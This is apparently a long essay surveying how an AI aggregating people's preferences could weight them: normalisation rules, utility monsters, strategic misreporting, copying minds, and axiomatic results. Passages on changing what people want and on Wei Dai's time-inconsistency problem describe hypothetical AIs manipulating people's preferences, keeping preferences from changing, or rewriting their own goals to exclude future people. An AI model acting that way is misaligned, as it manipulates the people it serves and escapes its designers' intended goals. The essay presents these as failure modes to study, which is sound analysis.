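The second user was not sure this was a problem, and suggested giving more of the ice cream to B because someone so preoccupied with stars might not enjoy it much. But the utilities here represent preferences, not enjoyment, and A would go to just as much trouble for an apple as B would. The user also suggested correcting A's utility function, since the wish was hopeless, but somebody replied that A would certainly not want that.

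Armstrong's version of the range rule avoids the original problem by taking the best and worst over the policies that an agent could follow, instead of over everything conceivable. If no policy affects the stars, the wish no longer counts toward A's range, and A's apple is worth 1 again. But this protection weakens as an AI becomes more capable. If one of its policies could raise the chance of an odd number by a single percentage point, the wish would add 0.99 to A's range, and A's apple would be worth about 0.5. If the AI could count the stars and destroy one when necessary, the apple would be worth 0.01 again, because of a technology that A may never have heard of.

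Range normalisation also requires a best outcome to exist. Another participant in the 2012 discussion imagined valuing every additional kitten equally, so that one kitten is exactly as good as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand kittens. This utility function has no maximum unless the number of possible kittens is limited. If the limit is a million, one kitten is worth at most a millionth of the scale. If the AI then discovers room for a billion, it must cut the weight it gives to each kitten, and to everything else the person wants, by a factor of a thousand.

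### Calibrating on familiar things

The commenter who proposed the stars example suggested calibrating on familiar outcomes instead. If the basket is one apple, A and B have equal claims to an apple, however A feels about the stars. But this rule does make A the utility monster, because A's wish for an odd number of stars now counts as much as 99 apples. Once an AI can destroy a star, it will do so for A's sake even if 98 other people each lose an apple as a result.

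A user who commented on Armstrong's earlier post proposed a basket of one dollar. This gives too much weight to anyone who hardly cares about dollars. Tomasik's fasting monk, for example, might value a dollar at a thousandth of what most people do, which would multiply his weight by a thousand. To fix this, the user suggested a very broad basket, such as a small fraction of everything you own. Armstrong objected that a dollar's value reflects only a person's immediate circumstances, so two people with nearly identical utility functions could get very different weights. The user replied that most actual decisions are about small changes in those circumstances.

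The user later noticed another difficulty. If each extra dollar brings someone less satisfaction than the one before, then taking money from them raises the value of their next dollar, and the rule reduces their weight. Suppose Rosa has $1,000 and Henry has $1,000,000, and for each of them doubling their money is always equally good, so their utility is the logarithm of their wealth. The last dollar is then worth 1,000 times as much on Rosa's scale as on Henry's, so the rule gives Henry 1,000 times her weight to make the two dollars equal. If the AI could divide their combined $1,001,000 however it liked, it would get the highest weighted sum by leaving Rosa with $1,000 and Henry with $1,000,000.

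If their fortunes were swapped, the AI would keep that division too. Calibrating on a dollar is equivalent to measuring willingness to pay, so it has the same bias towards the rich. A broader basket would reduce the bias but probably not remove it, because a poor person also has more to gain from a week's food. The user gave up on using the idea to combine moral theories, but still thought it was a sane approach for an AI that learns people's values.

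### Two people, two rules, two answers

So far, range and variance normalisation have agreed. They disagree about Grace and Leo, who face four options.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Leo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum after range normalisation | 1 | **1.05** | 1 | 0 |
| Sum after variance normalisation | **2.35** | 2.12 | 2 | 0 |

Their utilities already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation doesn't change them, and B wins. The standard deviation is about 0.43 for Grace's utilities and 0.5 for Leo's. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation gives the last row, in which A wins.

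Leo likes two of the options and doesn't like the other two, which spreads his utilities as widely as possible between 0 and 1. Grace loves one option and barely distinguishes the others. Variance normalisation therefore gives Leo about 85% of Grace's weight, but B wins only if he has at least 95%. Of Armstrong's other rules, max-mean also picks B, while mean-min and mean difference pick A.

Hausman has argued that range normalisation is the only way to compare the strength of people's preferences if utility simply represents that strength. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that many other rules would also allow the comparison. But Grace and Leo need a reason to use one of these rules, and having many to choose from doesn't give them one.

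### The case for variance normalisation

Sen had objected long before that range normalisation is no fairer than other equally symmetrical rules. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think we can choose between the rules by asking which gives everyone an equal say. Most of their paper is about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, so the equal say goes to theories rather than people. But in their abstract, they claim that variance normalisation is also the rule that most plausibly gives individuals an equal say.

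Suppose one person finds nine of ten options good and one terrible, while another finds nine bad and one wonderful. These preferences are mirror images, so neither person should count for more. Yet the max-mean rule gives the first person nine times the weight of the second, and the mean-min rule does the reverse. Range and variance normalisation give them equal weight.

The case against range normalisation uses the example of Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist view that sorts all actions into permissible and forbidden, and forbids lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. It therefore implies that Sophie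 should let her family die, even if her confidence in absolutism is only one in a hundred million.

The result is just as strange with people in place of theories. If eight billion people share Sophie's utilitarian view, counting each happy life as +1 and each life of agony as −1, each of them values saving a family of four at 4 out of a range of 20 billion. That adds up to 1.6 across all eight billion. Two absolutists who each put a full 1 on not lying would have a total of 2 and outvote them.

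The paper then makes "equal say" precise in two ways. The first is geometric. We can treat a utility function as a point whose coordinates are the utilities of the options, so Uma is at (0, 1, 3). Someone who is indifferent between all the options is at a point such as (2, 2, 2), and has no influence on which option has the highest total. The further a person is from the nearest point of complete indifference, the more say they have. Uma's nearest such point is (1.33, 1.33, 1.33), which is about 2.16 away, and Victor's is about 1.41 away. These distances are proportional to the standard deviations of their utilities, so making them equal is variance normalisation.

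This argument depends on using ordinary (Euclidean) distance. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate would instead support range normalisation, and measuring it by the sum of the differences would support a rule based on how far options are from the median on average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer ordinary distance because it treats all directions equally, but they admit that it is "not obviously correct" and that the choice is partly a matter of mathematical taste.

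Their second argument is about voting power. Suppose one more person joins a very large group, and we know nothing about what the others want. The chance that the newcomer tips the decision from one option to another is proportional to the gap between the two options on the newcomer's scale, because a larger gap can overturn a larger lead. If we give everyone the same chance of tipping a decision, we get the mean difference rule.

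But tipping a decision also matters more to the newcomer when the gap is large. The newcomer's expected gain is the chance of tipping the decision times what the newcomer gains by it, so it is proportional to the square of the gap. Averaged over all pairs of options, the squared gap is twice the variance. So giving everyone the same expected gain leads to variance normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think expected gain is the more natural meaning of voting power, and note that variance normalisation is the only rule that both arguments support.

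I find the second argument more persuasive because it starts from something people might care about, but it relies heavily on our not knowing what the others want. In a real population, nearly everyone wants to avoid famine, so options that involve famine are never close to winning, and no one's preferences about them will change the outcome. These options still add to the variance of anyone who fears famine, which reduces that person's weight in choices between other options. X has the same effect on Uma and Victor. It had no chance of winning, yet comparisons with it make up 10/14 of her variance and 5/6 of his.

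Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list three purposes a normalisation rule might serve. It might describe how strong people's preferences really are, correct for differences in strength that we consider unfair (for example, by limiting a utility monster), or produce an equitable agreement when there is no fact about strength. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to the first purpose.

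A preference utilitarian cannot treat these purposes as interchangeable. If Pruss is right that desires differ in intensity, equalising the spread of everyone's utilities gives a passionate person and an apathetic one the same influence, and the AI no longer satisfies preferences in proportion to their strength. If there is no fact about whose desires are stronger, equal say is a reasonable way to share control of the AI. Critics of equal say object that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. That objection makes equal say easier to defend for people such as Uma and Victor than for theories such as utilitarianism and absolutism.

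### Which outcomes are how probable?

Calculating a variance requires specifying how much each state counts towards the average. We counted the three states equally, but Mennen points out that this is impossible with infinitely many states, for which we need a probability distribution.

The choice of distribution can decide the result. Suppose we give X and Z a probability of 45% each and Y 10%. One of Victor's units is then worth about 2.19 of Uma's, and the AI picks Y. Depending on the probabilities, variance normalisation can make one of Victor's units worth between 0.5 and 3 of Uma's. That range includes the threshold of 2, so whoever sets the probabilities can determine which option the AI picks.

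How we list the options can also change the result. In Grace and Leo's case, variance normalisation chose A. If we list A twice, because the AI could record the decision in either black or blue ink, Grace's standard deviation rises to 0.48 and Leo's falls slightly to 0.49, so B wins by 2.14 to 2.07. Armstrong showed that range normalisation is the only one of his five rules that duplicates never affect. We could give the two versions of A half a share each, but then the AI needs a principle for deciding when two options are the same.

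Armstrong's bigger worry was about irrelevant information. Suppose that wet and dry days are equally likely. Uma cares only about one choice the AI makes on dry days, and Victor only about one it makes on wet days. If we normalise by the variance over all the AI's possible policies, the two have equal weight. Now suppose that on wet days the AI will also notice whether the light from a distant star is red or blue. Neither person cares about the colour, but the AI's choice on wet days can now depend on it. Many of its policies now give Victor what he wants on only half of the wet days, which narrows the spread of his utilities and raises his weight by about 41%. Range normalisation does not have this problem.

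The broad rule that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose also seems to avoid this problem, because it averages the variance over decisions rather than policies. Two kinds of wet day, each half as likely, together contribute as much to the average as the one kind did. But the rule still needs probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject using the decision-maker's current beliefs, because everyone's weight would then shift whenever the decision-maker learned something. They suggest using a fundamental prior, the probabilities one would assign before seeing any evidence.

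This keeps the weights stable, but different people may have different priors. Their reply is that anyone who combines preferences already has to settle on a single set of probabilities, as Alice and Bob's cake illustrated. That is fair, but variance normalisation also uses those probabilities to set how much each person counts. Evidence can correct the probabilities when they are used to predict what an action will lead to, but no evidence could show that Victor's weight is wrong.

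A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post pointed out one practical advantage of variance normalisation. An AI can estimate the spread of someone's utilities by sampling, but it would have to search an enormous space of possibilities to find their best and worst outcomes, and an adversary could exploit that search.

### Demski's comparison

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski has compared these rules with each other and with bargaining. He saw the theoretical appeal of variance normalisation, partly because it gives people no reason to misreport their preferences under certain assumptions. But a specialist in voting methods warned him that those assumptions are far from true in practice, and Demski came to think that range normalisation was probably better. He also noted that both rules violate independence, and wondered how bad that was.

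His main criticism is that normalisation makes the scales fair without making the outcome fair. Suppose two people have to divide a dollar and each values every cent equally. Under either rule, the dollar is worth the same amount to both, so every division has the same total, and the sum provides no reason to prefer 50 cents each to giving everything to one person. An equal split would have the highest total if each additional cent mattered a little less than the one before, but only because of how these two people happen to feel about money.

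Bargaining rules such as Nash's do recommend 50 cents each. Demski worried that they reward people who can make credible threats, and he thought this might be a reason to prefer normalisation after all. He left open whether any method could combine the advantages of both.

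## Can people gain weight by exaggerating, multiplying or changing preferences?

Normalisation keeps Victor from winning by multiplying all his utilities by 1,000. But once he knows how the AI sets the weights, he can change what he tells it, how many copies of him exist, or what he wants. The AI can also change what people want, and a sum of satisfied preferences includes no penalty for doing so.

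### Utility monsters

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a utility monster, a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. *Normalised, n-dimensional, utility monster* (2018) quotes his conclusion that the theory seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

Suppose the AI has 1,000 loaves to divide between the monster and 999 ordinary people. Each ordinary person wants one loaf and values it at 1. The monster wants every loaf and values each at 100. The AI gets the highest total value by giving the monster every loaf.

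A large enough crowd can have the same effect even if none of its members is unusual. If a trillion new minds with ordinary preferences come into existence, those preferences will decide almost everything. Limiting how much one individual counts doesn't prevent this, so the lone monster and the crowd need different remedies.

Digital minds might be monsters of either kind. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* instead calls beings with unusually great needs or a capacity for extraordinarily good lives "super-beneficiaries". Even if nobody violated anyone's rights, such beings could have stronger moral claims to state aid and natural resources, which would leave less for humans to claim.

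### Limiting what one individual can count for

The simplest remedy for the lone monster is to cap how much each individual's preferences can count. Under range normalisation, all 1,000 loaves together are worth 1 to the monster, so each is worth 0.001, while a single loaf is still worth 1 to everybody else. The AI therefore feeds the 999 people first and gives the monster the remaining loaf. It no longer sacrifices everyone to one individual, although if the monster really does want bread a hundred times as much as anyone else, it also no longer satisfies preferences in proportion to their strength.

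A LessWrong post, *Destroying the Utility Monster*, sets the ceiling through three rules. Everyone's utilities lie between −1 and 1, the utilities of an event and its negation sum to 0, and the utilities of independent events add together. As a result, the more independent wishes a person has, the less weight she can give each one on average. If a woman values finding a job at 0.6 and recovering from an illness at 0.6, getting both is worth 1.2, which is above the ceiling. To keep them equal, she has to lower each to 0.5 or less. Someone with a hundred equally strong, independent wishes can give each at most 0.01, while a man who wants only dead stingrays can give that wish a utility of 1. It takes a hundred people with the same hundred wishes to give any one of them as much total weight as his.

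One user in the discussion of Dolores's proposal considered scaling good and bad outcomes separately, so that good ones run from 0 to 1 and bad ones from −1 to 0. As the user noted, this distorts how good and bad outcomes compare. Suppose a pleasant walk is worth 1 to someone and torture is worth −100. This person would accept at most about a 1% chance of torture for the walk. After separate scaling, the two are worth 1 and −1, so the AI would rate a coin toss between them as equal to nothing happening.

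Even a ceiling that works does not protect minorities. In an example from *Normalised, n-dimensional, utility monster*, an action gives 51% of a group the best possible result, +1, and the other 49% the worst, −1. For 100 people the total is 51 − 49 = 2, so summing utilities favours the action. The post's author kept wanting to look for another solution, but decided that the action has to be ethical if there is no alternative.

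The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) doubts that Nozick's original objection is as strong as it seems. *Negative Utility Monsters* imagines a monster that starts out in massive suffering, which Chappell thinks may reverse our intuitions about whether to help it. According to the paper, a standard reply to Nozick is that there may be a limit to how well off one being can be. Benefits to one individual who starts from a neutral position could then never outweigh great harms to a great many. This reply leaves room for unlimited suffering, but a symmetrical scale from −1 to 1 does not. If one creature suffered as much as a million people in agony, its suffering would count only as much as one person's worst outcome, and the AI would rescue two ordinary people from their worst outcomes before rescuing the creature.

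Other remedies are meant to discourage the sacrifice without capping anybody. *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, also on LessWrong, treats total utility and equality as separate values, each with diminishing returns relative to the other. A monster needs more and more utility to make up for each further loss of equality. But if the value of total utility keeps growing without a ceiling, as a square root does, a monster whose utility has no upper limit can still gain enough to outweigh the loss. An AI that subtracts a penalty for inequality can also pick a gamble that everyone likes less than another, as we saw with Uma and Victor's coin toss.

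Freeman's respect coefficient has a similar weakness. At his suggested ratio of 10, the AI would still sacrifice people to the monster with the loaves, because the monster gains a hundred times what they lose.

### Exaggeration

A person can claim to be a utility monster without being one. If the AI simply adds up the numbers people report, Victor can triple his so that Y beats Z by 7 to 6. Uma can then multiply hers by 10 so that Z beats Y by 33 to 16, and neither of them has a reason to stop exaggerating.

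Range normalisation ends this race, but people can still gain by lying about how much they value their middle option. Victor's true values for X, Y and Z are 0, 1 and 0.5, and Z beats Y by 1.5 to 1.33. If he pretends to dislike Z as much as X, his values become 0, 1 and 0, and Y beats Z by 1.33 to 1. Uma can respond by pretending to dislike Y as much as X, which ties Y and Z at 1 each.

The same temptation exists for someone who has no idea what the others will report. Suppose Mina joins a very large group that has to choose between four bus routes, which she values at 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Her chance of tipping the decision between two routes is proportional to the gap she reports between them, and if she tips it, she gains the true gap. To measure how much she can expect to gain, we multiply the reported gap by the true gap for each pair of routes and add up the results. The exaggerated report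 in the table puts her two favorite routes at 1 and the other two at 0.

| | Honest report | Exaggerated report |
|---|---|---|
| Range normalisation | 2.08 | **2.40** |
| Variance normalisation | **5.77** | 4.80 |

The two rules use different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Under range normalisation, exaggerating raises Mina's expected gain by 15%. If everyone exaggerates, the method becomes approval voting, in which people mark each option as acceptable or not. Under variance normalisation, pushing her numbers to the extremes increases their spread, so the rule reduces her weight and her expected gain falls by 17%. Honest reporting is best for her under this rule, because her expected gain depends only on how closely her report correlates with what she wants.

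This protection works only if everyone shares the same beliefs about how likely the various outcomes are and the rule measures spread by those beliefs. Jameson Quinn, LessWrong's resident expert on voting theory, warned Demski against relying on this. He added that the resulting strategic voting is particularly bad compared with that under other normalisation rules.

Uma and Victor both know that X has no chance, but the rule measures spread over all three states. Victor can exploit this by placing X halfway between the other two, reporting 1 for X, 2 for Y and 0 for Z. His reported spread is the same as before, but the gap between Y and Z is twice as large, and Y now beats Z by 3.25 to 2.41. If Uma does the same in reverse, reporting 1 for X, 0 for Y and 2 for Z, all three states score 2.45. The AI may then choose X, which both of them like least. Under range normalisation, the corresponding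 lies left X at 0.

If the rule measured spread over Y and Z alone, the gap between them would always be two standard deviations, so Victor couldn't widen it. But the AI would have to know which options people consider real possibilities, and they could lie about that too.

Quinn also thought that we should ultimately judge a voting method by how good its results are, rather than by how well it resists lying. We can't expect complete resistance anyway. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if at least three options can win, somebody can sometimes gain by voting strategically under any method that leaves nothing to chance and has no dictator.

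An AI might read people's preferences from their brains or behaviour and ignore what they report. People could then no longer gain weight by lying, but they could by coming to hold extreme preferences. Under range normalisation, Victor would do better if he could talk himself into hating Z. Political movements already encourage people to see every compromise as a disaster, and an AI that gave such people more influence would add to the incentive to do this.

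### Copying

Wei Dai's 2010 LessWrong short story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* is set in 2045, when Dr. Evil has lost the race to build the first superintelligent AI. In a week, his rivals will switch on theirs, which will carry out Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with equal weight for every human being. Dr. Evil can scan brains, so he uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, leaving the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight.

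He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion nearly identical files compress to little more than the size of one. In case the AI counts identical copies as one person, he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive.

Some readers thought Dr. Evil's plan would fail because each copy would want to rule the world itself, so their trillion preferences would cancel out. But if Dr. Evil wants the world run in a particular way, no matter who runs it, the copies would agree. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's plan makes it easier to block an action than to approve one. This might save humanity from the worst of Dr. Evil's wishes, but with 99% of the weight, his copies could also block whatever everyone else wanted.

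The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the AI commit to killing all the clones of anyone who makes a trillion of them. Dr. Evil's cloning harms everybody else alive, so deterring it would increase utility. Wei Dai asked which utility function he meant, because Dr. Evil already has 99% of the sum by the time the AI starts adding. Alexander conceded that the commitment would stop later attempts but not apply retroactively. The designers themselves have to settle the rule about copies before the AI counts anyone.

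Dolores's safeguard against mass-produced minds fails for a related reason. It requires every action to serve both the minds alive now and all the minds that will exist. This stops an AI from using up our resources to create a trillion contented new minds, because that would be bad for us. But Dr. Evil made his copies before the AI started, so they are among the minds alive now, and both parts of the rule favour them.

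### When do two minds count as one?

To discount copies, the AI needs a criterion for when two minds count as one, or a measure of how much they overlap. Readers of Wei Dai's story proposed several options.

One suggestion was to count hours of unique experience. If a person has lived for 300,000 hours, a copy with one hour of its own counts as 1/300,000 of a person. Ten trillion such copies would give Dr. Evil the weight of only about 33 million people, though the commenter who suggested the rule thought they would be enough for him to win. To match eight billion people who have each lived 300,000 hours, he would need 2.4 quadrillion copies. The rule makes cheating harder, but cheap computing might make it feasible again in the future.

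The same commenter then proposed treating all minds with the same utility function as one, whatever they have experienced. Dr. Evil could get around this by giving each copy a different favourite colour. To prevent this, the AI would have to merge minds that are merely similar, which would also merge people who have never met but happen to agree. Another reader compared a suggestion of this kind to an election with one vote per party. A third asked whether identical twins who grew up together should count for less than two unrelated people.

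A further idea was to let each additional mind with the same goal add a tenth as much as the one before. The total can never exceed

1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + ... = 10/9

so Dr. Evil gets at most 1.11 votes however many copies he makes. But if the rule looks only at what people want, a million villagers who all want clean water get 1.11 votes too. Two people with unrelated whims have 2 votes and outvote them.

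We want the AI to treat a million villagers differently from a million copies even when both groups are unanimous. The villagers' agreement is evidence that clean water matters to many separate people, while the copies agree because one man duplicated himself. So the criterion has to depend on where minds came from as well as what they want. A cut-off date does this crudely, by counting only people who were alive before anybody had a reason to cheat. It would also prevent people from gaining weight by killing everyone who disagrees. One commenter asked why the population in 2000 should be considered fair, since some groups had grown faster than others over the previous century. Somebody replied that only deliberate changes should be disregarded. The objection to this was that Rome deliberately wiped out the Carthaginians, yet nobody proposes adding a couple of million Carthaginians to the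 count.

Another suggestion was to count every human mind that could exist, so that making copies would add nothing. Wei Dai answered that this requires defining which possible minds are human. If designers define this by closeness to a typical mind, they can get the result they want by choosing that mind. If they use the average of everyone alive as the typical mind, Dr. Evil can shift the average with his copies.

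Similarity is hard to use even when nobody is cheating. We could change a mind by imperceptible steps until it became a different one, and any sharp boundary between "the same" and "different" would fall between two minds we couldn't tell apart. A gradual discount avoids the boundary but has other problems. *the saturation view some responses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the value of variety in experience, mentions that an earlier version of the theory discounted experiences by their similarity. Its author dropped the idea because of problems that seemed serious.

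### Changing what people want

Under preference utilitarianism, an AI should make people's preferences and the world match. The philosopher Alexandra Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it can do this in two ways. If someone has a banana and wants an apple, the AI can supply an apple or make the person want the banana. The theory is neutral between these, since only the total amount of satisfaction counts.

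Zinke thinks that changing preferences is sometimes right. If a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no singing lessons will help, her parents might do well to interest her in painting. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one wants mountains while the other wants the sea, a friend who gets them to want the same destination makes it possible to satisfy both.

People's preferences about their own preferences may not stop the AI from changing what they want. If the teenager wants nobody to interfere with her ambition, Zinke argues, the AI can change that preference first and the ambition afterwards, so that she no longer minds the second change. A preference that forbids interference with itself would be harder to get around, but the AI could outweigh its violation by satisfying enough other preferences.

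If nothing stops the AI, it should build what Zinke calls a *preference adjustment machine*, which deletes every preference that the world does not satisfy and creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, people will long for it to be even. Total satisfaction reaches its maximum once everyone is in the machine.

Normalisation does not stop the machine from raising its score by changing people's preferences. If each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, the machine can change everybody's preferences so that each person is at 1, and no other policy can beat that. Improving the world for people as they are will almost always leave somebody below 1.

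The obvious fix is to satisfy people's actual preferences first and to change them only when that is impossible. Zinke finds that this rule fits the cases but that preference utilitarianism can't justify it. The natural reasons for the rule concern autonomy or being the author of one's own wishes, and neither has value for its own sake under the theory. That seems right, although a designer can add the rule as a further moral premise. The rule would still need refinement, because people sometimes want to change their own preferences, as when they buy books on dieting and saving. An AI that helped them would be doing something quite different from running the machine.

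### Creating people who are easy to please

An AI can also leave everyone's preferences alone and add new people. niplav (2023) imagines selecting embryos for a strong desire to have been born. If the preferences of possible people count, the AI should create as many such people as it can, even if they don't enjoy their lives much, because existing satisfies their strongest wish. An AI looking for whatever most prefers to exist might not create people at all. niplav suggests it could instead create intricate webs of diamond, each the size of a bacterium.

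Counting only the preferences that exist now does not reliably prevent this. Someone alive today might want as many instances of that very preference as possible. If the AI also counts each new instance, it will fill the universe with them. niplav adds that serving only existing preferences gives an AI a reason to stop them from changing, because a preference is usually more likely to be satisfied if its holder keeps it. Keeping preferences fixed would prevent people from reconsidering their values.

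### Why the AI would rewrite itself

Wei Dai turned these problems into a dilemma about time in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*. He started from a 2007 post on a utilitarian forum, in which a user called DanielLC asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe.

Wei Dai considered three goals for the AI. They differ in whose utilities it adds up when it evaluates a possible history of the world:

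- U counts everyone who ever exists in that history.
- U′ counts everyone alive at the moment when the AI makes a decision.
- U″ counts everyone alive at one fixed time, T0.

With U, the AI might kill everybody and replace them with people who are easier to satisfy. U′ avoids this, because the people alive when the AI decides would hate it. But the AI can foresee that U′ will change as people are born and die.

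Suppose Ida is the only person alive today. In a hundred years Omar will be the only one, and the AI will have to decide what to do with a valley. On an agreed scale, Ida values a meadow at 10 and a reservoir at 4, while Omar values the meadow at 4 and the reservoir at 10. If the AI keeps U′, it will build the reservoir for Omar. That future is worth 4 by Ida's utilities, which are the ones the AI uses today. If it rewrites its goal as U″, with today as T0, it will keep the meadow, which is worth 10. An AI that maximises its present utility function will therefore switch to U″ at once, and Omar's preferences will never count.

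A commenter objected that only a badly programmed AI would rewrite itself this way. U′ varies with time, so its "current" value is ambiguous, and replacing it with a constant function does change the AI's goal. We could design the AI to judge each moment by the people alive at that moment. It would then count Omar's 10 for the reservoir today and have no reason to rewrite itself. But it would also gain by making sure that whoever is alive in a hundred years is easy to please, which is the same problem U has.

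Another commenter was content with U″, because many people now alive care about future generations and their preferences would reflect that. Omar would then depend on Ida's generosity. Wei Dai doubted that any utilitarian would want the whole future to follow the preferences of those who happened to be alive at an arbitrary time.

Wei Dai looked for a solution in the economist Robin Hanson's approach, which takes account of everyone in the past and future and everyone who might have existed. If this means weighting every logically possible utility function equally, the sum is useless, because each function u has an opposite −u and the two add up to zero for every outcome. Any other answer requires weighting possible people unequally, and he found no worked-out scheme for choosing the weights.

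### Conditions for an acceptable measure

These failures suggest the following conditions:

- Nobody gains weight by reporting larger numbers, and other lies gain as little as possible given what people actually know about one another.
- No individual's preferences can outweigh everyone else's merely because they are enormous, but the measure does not ignore extreme suffering.
- Making copies of a mind brings no extra influence, while separate people who agree keep their separate votes.
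- The AI gets no credit for satisfying preferences that it instilled in people who, beforehand, did not want them.
- Creating people who are easy to please does not make up for failing the people who already exist.
- People born later have a say once they exist, and the AI has no reason to rewrite its goal to exclude them.

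## Can a list of desiderata choose the weights?

The LessWrong participant who suggested agreeing on desiderata hoped to avoid defending any particular measure. Designers would list general conditions for an acceptable way of combining preferences, look for a rule that meets them all, and give that rule to the AI. If exactly one rule qualifies, the conditions determine the weights, and nobody has to compare Uma with Victor directly. Economists have worked this way since Arrow and have proved many results about which lists of conditions lead to which rules.

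### The candidates

Six conditions come up most naturally from the problems so far:

- Rescaling someone's utility function makes no difference, because it doesn't change what the person wants.
- If two people swap preferences, the AI's choice stays the same. Economists call this *anonymity*, and it expresses the impartiality that attracts people to preference utilitarianism.
- The AI follows unanimous preferences (the Pareto condition). Otherwise it could choose something that everybody likes less than an alternative.
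- The AI's ranking of Y and Z depends only on how people rank Y and Z (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Otherwise an X that nobody will choose could decide between them.
- Copying a mind brings no extra influence, since otherwise the future belongs to whoever owns the most computers.
- Nobody gains by misreporting, since otherwise the AI acts on false information and rewards the people who supplied it.

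No rule meets all six conditions. Sen showed that if we can't compare utilities between people and there are at least three options, only dictatorships satisfy the first, third and fourth conditions, and anonymity excludes dictatorships. Gibbard's theorem rules out complete resistance to misreporting unless the AI leaves some choices to chance. So the designers have to weaken at least one condition. Independence looked like the least harmful one to give up, and most economists who have tried this started with it.

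### Weakening independence

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's conditions until exactly one rule met them: *relative utilitarianism*, which is range normalisation with equal weights. They say the main change was dropping the requirement to ignore how intense people's preferences are.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives a small example of what Arrow's version of independence forbids. One person values three options at 1, 0 and 0, and another values them at 1/3, 1 and 0. The totals are 4/3, 1 and 0, so the first option wins. If the first person comes to value the second option at 1/2, that option's total rises to 3/2 and it wins. Both people still rank the first two options as they did before, so independence forbids the AI from switching to the second. But the first person now loses only half as much when the second option wins,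 and it is hard to see why the AI should have to ignore that.

Dhillon and Mertens kept a much weaker condition, which concerns *redundant* options. An option is redundant if there is a gamble over the other options that everybody finds exactly as good. If people change their minds only about redundant options, the AI must rank the remaining options as before. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), which extends the condition to people with different beliefs, explains it as Arrow's independence restricted to such cases.

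We can test this on Grace and Leo, whose result under variance normalisation changed when we listed A twice. Both find the fifth option, E, exactly as good as A in the first case and exactly as good as D in the second, so E is redundant in both cases.

| | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Range, E as good as A | 1 | **1.05** |
| Range, E as good as D | 1 | **1.05** |
| Variance, E as good as A | 2.07 | **2.14** |
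| Variance, E as good as D | **2.53** | 2.17 |

Range normalisation meets this condition because a redundant option can never be anyone's only best or only worst option, so it can't change anyone's range. The condition alone excludes the main rival, variance normalisation, because every option affects the spread.

It still allows deleting X to change the result for Uma and Victor, though. X isn't redundant, because both of them find it worse than any gamble between Y and Z. Mennen made the same complaint about normalisation.

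### From varying weights to equal weights

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof from closely related conditions. They start from Harsanyi's theorem. If each person's utility is scaled from 0 to 1, the theorem gives the AI a positive weight for each person, but lets those weights vary with people's preferences. An AI could then give hardly any weight to people whose taste it considered bad, or extra weight to people with unusual preferences. Börgers and Choo add three conditions that stop the weights from varying in this way.

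The first is *separability*, which requires that the ratio between Uma's weight and Victor's depend only on what those two want. This rules out extra weight for unusual preferences, because whether Victor's preferences are unusual depends on everybody else's. Börgers and Choo prove that, with at least three people, each person's weight can then depend only on that person's own preferences.

The second desideratum, *invariance*, is that nobody's weight changes when they change their mind about a redundant option. Suppose Victor puts option a at 1, b at 0.6 and c at 0, and everyone else is indifferent between these three. Then b is redundant, since everyone finds it as good as a 60% chance of a with c otherwise. If Victor lowers b to 0.4, it is still redundant, so his weight must stay the same. By separability, it must also stay the same when the other people do care about a, b and c. We can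 turn any set of preferences into any other by changing one number at a time, provided that at each step some other option stays at 1 and another stays at 0. Victor's weight must therefore be the same whatever he wants, even if the AI considers his preferences bad.

Everyone now has a fixed weight, and anonymity makes the weights equal. The result depends mostly on invariance, and Börgers and Choo remark that a short argument shows it has surprisingly strong consequences.

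Their proof needs more than six times as many options as people, or over 48 billion options for eight billion people. This is less restrictive than it sounds. Börgers and Choo point out that there are probably many more possible income tax codes than US citizens. The proof also requires each person to care about some difference that matters to nobody else, so it doesn't cover populations in which two people want exactly the same things, such as one containing Dr. Evil's identical copies. If he gives each copy a slightly different wish, the proof may apply to them, and each copy would then get a full weight.

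Separability conflicts with the obvious defence against copying. Suppose William joins Uma and Victor, and the AI makes people with the same preferences share one vote. Victor has half of Uma's weight if William shares his preferences, but the same weight as Uma if all three want different things. The ratio between Victor's and Uma's weights therefore depends on William, which separability forbids. Designers could decide who counts as a separate person before they apply the list, but they couldn't use the list to make that decision.

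Börgers and Choo offer their conditions as a description of how a planner might behave, and say that the conditions' moral appeal is irrelevant to their purpose. A designer who wants to use the result therefore has to supply the moral argument, which must also defend an assumption behind every list of this kind, that the AI has only preferences to work with. In Pruss's brownie example, two people have identical preferences, but one wants the brownie far more, and no condition on this list lets the AI take account of that. If desires do have a strength that is independent of preferences, the designers have excluded it by assumption.

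### An impartiality condition

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule without considering how the AI would treat populations with different preferences. They add one condition to Harsanyi's premises for a single population. If two people have opposing and equally strong preferences between two options, and everyone else is indifferent, then the AI must be indifferent too.

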